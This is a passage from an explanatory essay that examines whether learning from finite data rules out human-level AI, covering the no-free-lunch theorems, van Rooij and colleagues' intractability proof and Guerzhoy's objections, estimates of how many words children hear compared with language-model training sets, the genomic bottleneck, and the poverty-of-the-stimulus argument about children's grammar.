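To prove mathematically that finite experience rules out general intelligence, someone would need a theorem that every learner with finite data fails to become generally intelligent in the world we live in. The no-free-lunch theorems show instead that for every learner there is some possible world in which it fails. Usually, either no learner could have succeeded in that world or a different learner would have. The quantifiers are in a different order, so the second statement doesn't imply the first, just as the fact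 that every lock has a key doesn't imply that one key opens every lock. If the inference were valid, it would also apply to people, who have learned a great deal from finite experience.

Finite data limit what any learner can know or do. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives a simple example. If someone has three siblings and says only that the first is male and the second is female, no intelligence can work out the sex of the third. The missing information has to come from more data or from what the learner already knows. A learner also cannot be certain that the future will resemble the past, or be competent at tasks unrelated to both its experience and its bias. These limits apply to people as much as to machines, so they cannot be what makes people generally intelligent and machines not.

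The mathematics therefore refutes the claim that finite data by itself rules out general intelligence as a matter of logic. The remaining question is what kind of bias a learner needs. Every successful learner needs a bias that suits its world, but none of these theorems requires that bias to be rich, innate or specific to a subject. A preference for simple rules might be enough, or a child might need much more. The theorems also leave open whether any learner could find the right rules in the time available, a question addressed by a separate proof that human-level AI is intractable.

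## The claimed proof that human-level AI cannot feasibly be learned from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that they have proved something close to the computational claim, which is that finding human-level behaviour in the data would take too long. Their main concern is psychology, where they want researchers to use ideas from computing to build theories of the mind, and they think attempts to build an actual mind get in the way. They grant for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person is possible in principle. But they argue that finding such a program by learning from human behaviour is intractable, and that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

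### Intractable problems and reductions

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. Otherwise the problem is intractable. At a billion steps a second, a method that takes n³ steps handles an 80-bit input in about half a millisecond. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 13 days for 50 bits, 37 years for 60 bits and 38 million years for 80 bits.

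Many problems, such as sudoku puzzles, have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find. Computer scientists call the class of problems with easily checked solutions NP, and the class of easily solved problems P. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Almost all experts believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Such a method would also break today's encryption and automate the proofs of mathematical theorems (Quanta Magazine, 2023). Van Rooij and colleagues use "intractable" to mean NP-hard, so their theorem depends on this unproven belief. It also depends on the belief that methods that make random choices would not help.

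To show that a new problem is hard, researchers usually use a reduction, which is a recipe for solving one problem using a method for another. For example, you can find the middle value of a list by sorting it and reading off the middle entry, so finding the middle value can't be much harder than sorting. Likewise, if a fast method for a new problem would also solve an old problem that is known to be intractable, the new problem must be intractable too. For this argument to work, the reduction has to turn every case of the old problem into a genuine case of the new one.

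### An engineer with ideal resources

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw examples of human behaviour whenever she likes. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and none contains errors or irrelevant details. Ingenia may use any learning method, including those not yet invented. Real engineers train their systems on messy internet text, so van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable for Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for everyone else.

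They call the formal version of her task AI-by-Learning. A string of n binary digits describes each situation s. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the smaller set that people might show in situation s. Ingenia must find a program A, at most K bits long, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of a random guess, and ε(n) is a small margin above it. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, ten of which are human-like in any given situation. A random guess is right 1 per cent of the time. With 100-bit situations and a margin of 1/n², Ingenia's program would need to be right only 1.01 per cent of the time. Her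 method needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

The limit K stands for the memory available to store the program. Van Rooij and colleagues assume only that the candidates include something at least as powerful as simple neural networks or logic circuits. The theorem holds even if every candidate runs quickly, so the difficulty is in finding the program, not running it.

### The proof step by step

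The old problem in this reduction is Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection with people. It starts with a source of random pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. It is guaranteed that either an efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y correctly from x, or no program of that size is right with a probability of more than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is 1/2, the extra term is about one in a thousand for n = 100 and one in a million for n = 400. The task is to work out whether a perfect program exists or every short program does barely better than chance. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two possibilities are so far apart.

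The proof supposes that a fast learning method, M, solves AI-by-Learning. It then uses M to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

1. Give M the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, with each x as a "situation" and each y as the "behaviour".
2. Test the program that M produces on fresh pairs.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

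Suppose that whenever a perfect program exists, one in twenty runs of M produces a program that is right 55 per cent of the time. The chance that none of 200 runs produces one is about 1 in 28,500. With 10,000 fresh pairs in each test, a program that guesses is very unlikely to score above 53 per cent, and one that is right 55 per cent of the time is very unlikely to score below it. If no short program can beat a coin toss, M cannot produce one that does, so the answer will almost certainly be correct in that case too.

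If M is fast, the whole procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance in a feasible time, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that M cannot exist, and call this the Ingenia theorem.

### The theorem is about time, not the amount of data

The theorem concerns the time needed to learn from data, not the amount of information in them, since Ingenia can draw as many samples as she has time for. According to the sample-size formula from learning theory, finite data often contain enough information, because a short program that fits many random examples is very likely to do well on new ones. A learner with unlimited time could try programs one by one until one fitted. According to the theorem, no method can find such a program quickly for every possible source of data.

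Van Rooij and colleagues also say that scaling up would take astronomical numbers of samples as well as astronomical amounts of time. But when a perfect program exists, the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to the program's length. Even if the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would support the computational claim but not the logical one.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the theorem does not apply to human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with examples that come from people, but in the proof the examples can come from any source that a fast process can sample. Computer scientists call such a source sampleable, which means that an algorithm can turn random bits into examples with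 the right probabilities (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026).

A learning method could work very well on human behaviour and still fail on the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof assumes that M can learn human behaviour, then gives it those pairs. Guerzhoy points out that the paper's appendix requires M to learn "regardless of the distribution". This requirement makes the proof work, but it turns AI-by-Learning into the problem of learning any efficiently generated pattern from examples, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some such patterns are not feasibly learnable. If the requirement is dropped, AI-by-Learning is about human behaviour, but the reduction fails.

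Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Human chess moves follow the rules of chess, and people rarely produce ungrammatical jumbles of words. Natural images, which make up many of the situations people respond to, are also highly structured. Guerzhoy contrasts this with behaviour generated by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows a feasible way to recover the input from the output. Such behaviour can be impossible to learn in practice even if it can be sampled, but van Rooij and colleagues do not show that human behaviour is like this.

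Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing human behaviour with labels for the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that learning to classify these pictures is intractable, yet neural networks have done this since 2012. A defender could reply that ImageNet is limited in size, whereas intractability concerns how the work grows. That reply does not apply to Guerzhoy's simpler example, learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. This is easy to learn for pictures of any size, but the proof would imply that it is intractable too.

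The theorem is a worst-case result, meaning that every fast method fails on some source of data, much as every learner fails in some possible world under the no-free-lunch theorems. Guerzhoy draws a comparison with SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of yes/no variables can meet a list of conditions. SAT is NP-hard in general, but a fast method always solves it when no condition involves more than two variables. The general hardness of SAT therefore doesn't show that a particular SAT puzzle is hard. Likewise, to show that human behaviour is hard to learn, van Rooij and colleagues would have to use facts about human behaviour.

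The same gap undermines their claim that the theorem gives a lower limit on how hard the task is for real engineers. They make Ingenia's task easier by giving her perfect data and a very low pass mark, but harder by requiring her method to work on every sampleable source. They don't show that the second change matters less than the first.

### Whether the proof can be repaired

Guerzhoy thinks a proof about people would first need a precise mathematical description of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. Even with such a description, it is hard to make sense of the idea that one fixed target is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program generates human behaviour. If K is large enough, a "learner" that ignores its data and prints this program would solve the problem at once. Nobody knows how to write that learner, but in complexity theory a problem is tractable if a fast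 method exists, whether or not anyone knows it. A proof would therefore have to cover a range of possible targets, and someone would then have to explain why engineers need a method that works for all of them.

The learner that prints the answer is an extreme case of built-in structure. More realistic learners have biases that suit their subject without containing the answer. Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional network, the type of neural network that first did well on ImageNet. Its layout suits natural images because neighbouring points in them tend to belong together. The Ingenia theorem allows any method, including those with strong biases, but it requires success on every source, which removes the advantage of a bias that suits human behaviour. Nobody knows whether a bias good enough for human-level AI is within reach, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it is.

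Another possible repair relies on people's ability to follow procedures. Someone with pen and paper can encrypt messages with a secret key, so human behaviour includes patterns that no feasible learner could predict. Guerzhoy replies that people can't carry out just any procedure in their heads. If the data include the written intermediate steps, learning may become much easier. If the data leave out the secret key, a learner's failure to predict the output is neither surprising nor interesting, since another person couldn't predict it either.

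This repair is harder still because the theorem counts a learner as successful if it does measurably better than chance. Suppose each situation has two possible responses, one of them human-like, and a learner masters only 1 per cent of situations and guesses in the rest. It will be right 50.5 per cent of the time, which meets that standard. AI-by-Learning would therefore be intractable only if almost all human behaviour were unpredictable.

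### The defenders' replies

Van Rooij and colleagues anticipate the objection that current AI systems already behave a lot like people. They answer that the likeness disappears under rigorous testing, and that anyone who finds a system very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". They may be right that many impressive results would not survive better tests, but a system can fail difficult tests and still do much better than chance, which is all that AI-by-Learning requires. Even a program that always predicts "the" as the next word in English text is right about one time in twenty, far more often than a random guess from a vocabulary of thousands. Text is only one part of human behaviour, but this part at least is unlike the worst case in the proof.

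They also write that however much AI improves, it will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". This is compatible with very good performance. A system that is right in 99 per cent of all possible 100-bit situations is still wrong in more than 10²⁸ of them.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that building a mind one ability at a time would be intractable too. If engineers could build and combine the parts quickly, they could build the whole quickly, which the theorem rules out. This reasoning is valid, but it depends on the theorem applying to human minds.

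One of their points comes closer to answering Guerzhoy. He reports that van Rooij considers it important that the theorem covers only sampleable sources, not every definable source. This is a real restriction. *Samplability Makes Learning Easier* (2026), a paper in theoretical computer science, says it is arguably too strict to require fast learners to handle sources from which no fast process could draw even one example. But the remaining sources still include the output of ciphers. If ruling out some unrealistic sources makes learning easier, ruling out the rest might make it easier still.

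In its report on a talk by van Rooij, Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch online journal of language studies, states that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That qualification brings the claim closer to what the proof supports, because an engineer with a good inductive bias does make additional assumptions.

Van Rooij and Guest restated the argument in June 2026 without that qualification. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article for psychologists, they write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. They reason that existing AI systems took months or years to build, not eons, so these systems cannot realistically have people's general abilities. The main text treats the 2024 theorem as established and does not discuss Guerzhoy's objection, although *Computational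 Brain & Behavior*, which published the theorem, has since accepted his critique.

Van Rooij and Guest also make a point that does not depend on the theorem. They say that existing computer models of reasoning, planning and similar abilities either run in feasible time but handle only a narrow range of inputs, or handle a wide range but take infeasibly long. If so, nobody yet has a good computational explanation of these abilities. But people do reason and plan in feasible time, so if thinking is computation, as van Rooij and Guest accept, some feasible process must be doing it. The lack of an explanation shows how little psychologists understand that process, and leaves open whether training could produce it in a machine.

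### Whether human learning is a counterexample

Van Rooij and colleagues can accept that children acquire human-level abilities within a couple of decades and still hold that their theorem is true. Children do not face Ingenia's problem, which is to search through all programs of a given length for one that matches a set of recorded behaviours. They start with a human brain, and they can act, ask questions and get help.

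General intelligence doesn't require the ability to learn every sampleable pattern, which is what the theorem rules out. People are generally intelligent, yet no child or adult could learn to predict the output of a good cipher from examples. A machine's inability to learn every such pattern is therefore no reason to deny that it could be generally intelligent. A machine also wouldn't have to act like a person to be generally intelligent. A program can play excellent chess without choosing the moves a person would.

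Evolution is a more serious problem for anyone who thinks that producing human-level minds is infeasible. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, Guerzhoy (2026) notes that the Earth, a physical system, produced organisms that use language. He argues that if producing them is intractable on the assumption that P and NP differ, then either the assumption is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, which we would notice only because it produced us. He finds it easier to doubt the assumption than to believe in such luck.

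His own criticism of the Ingenia theorem suggests a less dramatic explanation, that a problem can be hard in general even if the particular case evolution had to solve is not. P and NP could then differ, as most experts believe, without human minds being a miracle. Evolution's success also doesn't show that engineers could repeat its search. Nor did evolution learn by copying examples of human behaviour, because none existed yet.

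Van Rooij and colleagues can use the theorem as a good reply to anyone who thinks a general learning method must succeed with enough data. Unless most experts are wrong about NP, no fast method can learn every efficiently generated pattern. Guerzhoy agrees with them that nobody has proved AGI is inevitable, but their claim that learning human-level AI from data is computationally infeasible is also unproven. If human-level behaviour is feasible to learn only with a suitable head start, much depends on how large a head start evolution could give a child.

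## How much data people receive and how much evolution could have stored

How much of a head start children need depends on how much data they receive. Researchers can measure the amount of language fairly directly, and it is tiny next to the text that AI developers use to train their models. Visual input and evolution's contribution are much harder to measure.

### How many words children hear

For decades the usual figures for how many words children hear came from the psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley, who visited 42 American families for an hour a month and scaled up from what they recorded. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) uses their work to estimate that American children hear 10 to 33 million words by age three. But an hour a month is a small sample, and parents may talk more when a visitor is listening.

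In 2017 Jill Gilkerson and colleagues published a much larger study of 329 families around Denver, whose children wore small recorders in their pockets. Software estimated how many words adults spoke near the child over 12 hours, including words meant for other people but not those from the television. After the first few months of life, the average was about 12,600 words a day, or 4.6 million a year. Families varied, and the range within one standard deviation of the average was 3.0 to 6.2 million words a year.

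Many later estimates start from these recordings. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report of a contest to train language models on roughly the amount of language a child receives, uses a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) lists three published estimates for age five that together span 6 to 60 million words. The psychologist Michael Frank's *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) gives a similar range of 100,000 to 1 million words a month, with 30 to 40 million by age three as a rough upper bound. The Denver average works out at about 380,000 words a month.

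A higher estimate in *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) looks doubtful. The paper extrapolates from the Denver study to between 100 million and 1 billion words by age 13, but multiplying the Denver average by 13 years gives only 60 million. To reach a billion, a child would have to hear about 220 words every waking minute, which is faster than most people talk.

Researchers at Princeton University have since recorded children far more densely. In *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026) describe putting cameras and microphones in 15 homes and recording 17 infants for 12 to 14 hours a day. They have fully processed the data for eight of the families. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) reports between 6 and 27 million transcribed words for each child in these homes. Recording lasted between 495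 and 990 days, which probably accounts for some of the spread.

These totals leave out speech at bedtime, in the car or anywhere else outside the home. They also include some speech that the child wasn't there to hear, because the software was wrong about a quarter of the minutes in which it placed an infant near speech. The transcripts differ from a human transcriber's version by about one error for every two words, though two human transcribers differ from each other by nearly as much, because much household speech is faint or overlapping. Transcripts of the same speech agree more closely on how many words were said than on which words they were. Even with these errors, the Princeton totals fall within the range that researchers had inferred from much smaller samples.

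### The ratio between people and models

*The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay about how inefficiently AI systems learn, extends the count to adulthood by assuming that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, this gives

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words.

The assumption is generous for small children, who sleep more and who heard only about 1,050 adult words an hour in the Denver study, but older children also read. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives rough limits for a 20-year-old. Someone who heard and read little growing up might have heard or read 30 million words in total, while someone who reads two or three books a week might have reached 400 million.

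According to the essay, developers train the leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A token is about three quarters of a word, so 30 trillion tokens are about 22.5 trillion words. The table shows how many times more words a model receives than a person does.

| Person | Words | Training set of 30 trillion tokens | Training set of 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20, little speech or reading | 30 million | 750,000 times | 7.5 million times |
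| Age 18, 2,000 words an hour | 210 million | 107,000 times | 1.1 million times |
| Age 20, heavy reader | 400 million | 56,000 times | 560,000 times |

The essay's figure of "close to a million fold" therefore requires a training set near the top of its range. The smaller training set also gives a ratio of about a million when compared with the 23 million words that a five-year-old has heard at the Denver average. This comparison is fair if general intelligence means learning efficiently, because, as Frank points out, even children who hear far fewer words than others can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

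Some published comparisons are out of date. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At the Denver average, a person would receive about 420 billion words in that time, roughly the size of the training set for GPT-3, a 2020 model. Receiving 30 trillion tokens at that average would take nearly five million years.

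A model also learns far more subjects and languages than any one person does, which explains part of the difference. Frank adds that researchers often give models hard reasoning problems while giving children simple tasks with plenty of help. He still expects a large gap after fairer testing, since human adults can pass most of the models' tests and have encountered far less language.

A single ratio also leaves out how much children's learning changes as they grow. In his 2026 paper, Frank started from a simple model in which a child begins to say a word after hearing it enough times. If every hearing counted equally, doubling a child's age would double the odds that the child says a given word. Frank instead let the odds grow as age to the power κ, and fitted the model to parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. His estimates of κ lie between 10.6 and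 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by more than 1,500. For small language models that he trained on speech to children, κ stayed near 1.

A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. Frank suggests that older children remember more, process speech faster and use the words they know to work out new ones. The parents reported only the words their children said, so some of the acceleration may come from better pronunciation and more willingness to talk. If most of it reflects learning, children learn much more per word heard when they are older.

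### Counting what comes through the senses

Words are only a small part of what children take in. LeCun used the following estimate to compare what a small child sees with the public text on the internet.

1. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds.
2. The two optic nerves together have about two million fibres.
3. Each fibre carries about one byte a second.
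4. Multiplying these together gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

At three bytes a token, 30 trillion tokens of text come to 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, about the same as the child's total. In an earlier version from 2024, LeCun assumed ten bytes a second for each fibre, so the child's total was far larger than the text's. The third step is uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

A bigger dispute is whether raw bytes are the right unit. Most of what the eye sends is predictable, because a wall looks much the same now as it did a second ago. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people take in about a billion bits a second through their senses but act on only about ten, whether they are typing, talking or playing a video game. At ten bits a second, 16,000 hours come to 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's total. That rate is probably too strict a measure of what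 people learn from, since they remember a good deal that they never act on.

*On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023), another essay, argues that repetition is useful because seeing the same things repeatedly teaches a learner what matters and what it can ignore. In support, it mentions that AI models improve when they go through the same data several times with small alterations. So a second look at the same wall may help the learner even if it adds almost no information in the mathematical sense.

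*The data black hole at the center of AI* converts all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood into tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. By that count, a training set of 30 trillion tokens is roughly 100 to 1,000 times larger. Depending on the unit, a child receives more data than a language model, about the same amount, or far less. Looking at people who have gone without a large part of the usual data is more informative.

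### People who are blind or deaf from birth

A child who is blind from birth receives almost none of the bytes in LeCun's estimate. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman followed a few such children as they learned English, and described the results in *Language and Experience* (1985). The children started to talk somewhat late, but by about age three their language was much like that of sighted children.

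One of them, Kelli, even understood verbs about seeing well. When someone told her to look up, she raised her hands and kept her head still, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds turned their faces upwards. When someone told her to touch an object but not look at it, she tapped it, and when they then let her look, she explored it with her hands. She also understood that other people see with their eyes and can see from a distance. Landau and Gleitman argued that she had learned much of this from the kinds of sentence in which "look" and "see" appear, helped by built-in expectations about what verbs can mean.

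*The data black hole at the center of AI* uses blind people as evidence that human intelligence doesn't come from the large amount of sensory data people receive. This seems right for vision. Blind children miss something, since no description told Kelli what red looks like, but they still become generally intelligent in the ordinary sense. They also handle objects, move around and hear what happens when they drop things, so their example doesn't show that a learner could manage without any senses.

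The essay makes the same argument about deaf people, and adds that those who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. This claim is doubtful for deaf children whose parents sign, because they have a full language from birth. But most deaf children have hearing parents, and many of these children encounter little language they can perceive until they are several years old, so their experience shows the effects of lacking language itself.

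Elissa Newport reported in 1990 on deaf adults who had used American Sign Language for at least thirty years. Some had learned it from birth, some had started between four and six, and others had started after twelve. All had mastered basic word order. But the later they had started, the more mistakes they made with the parts that signers combine into complex signs, even after decades of practice.

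A late start is only part of the explanation. In a 2002 study, Rachel Mayberry and colleagues compared deaf adults who had begun to sign at similar ages. Some had learned to speak as small children before they lost their hearing. They did much better with complex signed sentences than people who were born deaf and had met little language of any kind in early childhood. A first language seems to prepare people to learn a second, even when one is spoken and the other is signed.

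The effects can go beyond language. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language and communicated with gestures of their own. They had jobs and friends and handled money, but they often made mistakes when they tried to match a set of more than three objects with an equal number of others.

These adults could clearly learn and solve problems, so even this much deprivation doesn't eliminate general intelligence. But it does lasting damage to particular abilities, even though very little data is missing. At six bytes a word, the 23 million words of the first five years come to about 140 megabytes, roughly a millionth of LeCun's visual total. Children who lose nearly all of the visual data can still learn to talk and reason normally, but missing the far smaller amount of language data at the wrong age leaves deficits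 that later experience doesn't fully repair. The number of bytes is therefore a poor measure of how much a child has to learn from.

### How much fits in a genome

A common reply to the data ratio is that evolution was the real training and a child's own experience only completes it. Earlier animals have certainly had more experience between them than any training set contains, but children inherit none of it directly. They inherit a genome, the cell that reads it, and whatever their parents and culture teach them.

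The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes two bits to store, so the total is 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The essay's figure of 3 gigabytes counts a whole byte for each base pair. Much of the genome concerns parts of the body other than the brain or has no known function. Evolution may also have had time to shape only a small part of it. The geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated in 1961 that natural selection had added about 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, since animals became common in the Cambrian period. His estimate relied on simplified assumptions about how fast selection works.

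A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a list of where every connection goes would need about 460 terabytes, the capacity of some 600,000 genomes. Even one bit per connection would fill nearly 17,000 genomes. The genome also could not hold the roughly 5 trillion parameters that the essay attributes to a leading AI model.

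The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the "genomic bottleneck" in 2019. It does not affect every animal. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and listing them all would take about 7 kilobytes, while its genome holds 25 megabytes. In larger brains, genes have to specify wiring through general rules, such as one that makes cells of one type connect to nearby cells of another. One such rule can set up millions of connections.

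Zador, Sergey Shuvaev and colleagues tested the idea with artificial networks in a 2024 paper. They gave every neuron in a large network a label, a bit like the pattern of active genes in a cell. A second, much smaller network took the labels of any two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them. They adjusted the small network until the large network it produced could do a task, such as recognising images, without any training of its own.

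Even when the small network had several orders of magnitude fewer parameters than the large one, the large one started out almost as good as a fully trained network. On the harder tasks, but not the simple ones, the compressed version also adapted better to new tasks and data, apparently because the bottleneck had kept the general features of the wiring and dropped the details. These results show that a short description can hold a working skill, but they are weaker evidence about evolution because the researchers found the wiring with ordinary training methods on large sets of examples.

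### Why a small genome can carry a strong prior

The small amount of room for storing a prior doesn't mean that people must start with only a weak one, and the sample-size formula from learning theory shows why. By that formula, 8.8 × 10³¹ examples would suffice for a learner that faces 100 yes/no features and rules nothing out.

Suppose a second learner is born knowing which ten of the 100 features matter. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten features from 100, so this knowledge takes 44 bits, or less than six bytes, to write down. Yet those 44 bits rule out all but 2¹⁰²⁴ of the 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules, so about 71,000 examples now suffice.

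Convolutional networks work in a similar way. If each of an image's million points connects to each of a million units in the next layer, the network has a trillion connection strengths to learn. Applying the same three-by-three filter everywhere reduces that to nine. A programmer can write that instruction in a line of code, and sharing the filter helps because natural images have similar patterns in different places.

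The genome is also large enough to hold built-in knowledge of language. In 2019 Frank Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated that an English speaker stores about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, of information about the language. Nearly all of it, about 12 million bits, concerns the meanings of some 40,000 words. The sounds of the words take about 400,000 bits and their frequencies about 80,000. They estimated only about 700 bits for syntax, based on how many ways of grouping the words in a set of sentences a learner has to rule out. Linguists with more elaborate theories of grammar would probably give a higher figure.

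The headline of The Swaddle's *Kids’ Brains Absorb 1.5 MB of Data* is misleading, because 1.5 MB is an estimate of how much people store. The 210 million words they receive by age 18 would take up more than a gigabyte as plain text. The article quotes Piantadosi as saying that children must have "really pretty impressive learning mechanisms" to remember so much.

A few hundred bits of syntax, or even a few hundred thousand, would easily fit in the genome. But they could also be learnable from tens of millions of words, so the small amount of information does not favour nativists or empiricists. Word meanings would also fit in the genome, but vocabularies differ between languages and change within a few generations, far too fast for evolution to encode them in genes. Most of what people know about their own language must therefore come from experience.

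### Inheriting a way to learn

*The data black hole at the center of AI* suggests that evolution found good settings for learning and good measures of success, while the equivalent of training a model's parameters still happens within a lifetime. It draws on an argument by the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who proposed with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording in 2016 that different parts of the brain learn by improving on different internal measures. Evolution would have supplied these measures and could have made them change as a child grows.

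Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, holds a related view. He thinks that about 96 per cent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, starts without useful content and learns everything within a lifetime. But the brainstem and hypothalamus contain circuits that genes specify in detail. These circuits produce hunger, pain, fear and an interest in other people, and so determine what is worth learning for the rest of the brain. On this view, a child inherits reactions that make friendly company rewarding, but no knowledge of what a friend is.

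Shimon Ullman and colleagues showed in 2012 how a small built-in cue can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Hands are hard for a computer to recognise because they change shape so much and are often small or partly hidden. The researchers gave a program one innate tendency, to notice when a moving thing made a still thing move. Hands do this constantly, so the program collected its own examples of hands from unlabelled videos. Once it could find hands, it used them to learn to tell where people were looking, since people usually look at an object when they pick it up.

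A list of rewards and cues like these could fit in a genome much more easily than a store of knowledge could. But nobody has a complete list or has shown that one would be enough to produce a mind like a person's. Many nativists would say that such a list leaves out innate concepts of objects, number or grammar. If Marblestone and Byrnes are right, engineers could in principle copy what is innate, so the built-in structure claim gives no reason to think that machines must stay behind.

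Pre-training sets the parameters of one model directly from data. On this view, evolution would be more like the engineers' work before training, when they choose the design of the network, the learning procedure and the penalty. The programs that specify these choices are tiny compared with the finished model. Evolution would then explain why people learn efficiently, but the experience of earlier animals would not count as extra data on the child's side of the ratio.

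The essay's author also asks why, if pre-training makes up for evolution, models still need so much data afterwards. People who can already program don't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. He writes that developers hire at least hundreds of experts to produce examples and marking guides for each new skill they want a model to have. Evolution cannot have prepared anyone for a particular programming language, so inherited knowledge of specific subjects would not explain why people learn one with so little teaching. An inherited way of learning might explain it, and so might the habits and concepts people build up during childhood, as the growing efficiency of Frank's toddlers suggests.

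## Children's grammar and the argument for innate linguistic knowledge

The rules of grammar contain so little information that children could either inherit or learn them. Since the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky has argued that children inherit part of this knowledge, because the speech they hear could not have taught them all of it. In 1980 he named this argument the poverty of the stimulus. It makes the built-in structure claim easier to test because it identifies a particular piece of structure. Unlike Gold's theorem, which is about a learner that eventually hears every sentence of a language, Chomsky's argument is about certain sentences that children seldom or never hear.

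### The argument and its standard example

English speakers turn many statements into yes/no questions by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "is" or "can", to the front. "The man is happy" becomes "Is the man happy?" A child who heard only short questions could explain them with a rule that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The correct rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results for a sentence such as "The man who is tall is happy".

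- The first-verb rule gives "Is the man who tall is happy?", which no English speaker would accept.
- The main-clause rule gives "Is the man who is tall happy?"

To apply the main-clause rule, a speaker has to treat "the man who is tall" as a single unit, and such a unit can be any length. Linguists call a rule structure-dependent if it refers to units like this and not just to word order. Chomsky's argument about the example has five steps.

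1. Children know the main-clause rule.
2. Nearly all the questions they hear fit the first-verb rule equally well.
3. The sentences that would rule out the first-verb rule are absent from what children hear, or too rare to help.
4. So something in the child favours the main-clause rule.
5. That something is innate knowledge about language.

Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, defend the argument and point out that the first-verb rule is one of many wrong rules that fit short questions. A child could also move the last auxiliary, or the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number. As with "green" and "grue", no finite set of sentences excludes every such rule, so step 4 is true in at least a weak sense. The disagreement is about how much the child's bias must contribute, and whether step 5 follows.

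### What children say

Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, tested the first step on 30 children aged three to five. Each child asked questions to a doll of the *Star Wars* character Jabba the Hutt. An experimenter would say, for example, "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy", and the child had to ask the question. The children gave 168 responses to the test sentences.

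| Type of answer | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse happy? | 101 |
| Extra auxiliary | Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy? | 39 |
| Fresh start | Is the boy that is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy? | 15 |
| First-verb rule | Is the boy that watching Mickey Mouse is happy? | 0 |
| Other errors | | 13 |

The younger half of the children got 62 per cent of the questions wrong and the older half 20 per cent, but none made the mistake that the first-verb rule predicts. Crain and Nakayama took this as support for Chomsky's view that children never consider rules of that kind.

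The most common error, putting an extra "is" at the front, makes the result harder to interpret. Nearly all the test sentences contained "is" twice, so the extra one could have been a copy of either. A child who copied the first "is" and forgot to delete the original would have been following something close to the first-verb rule.

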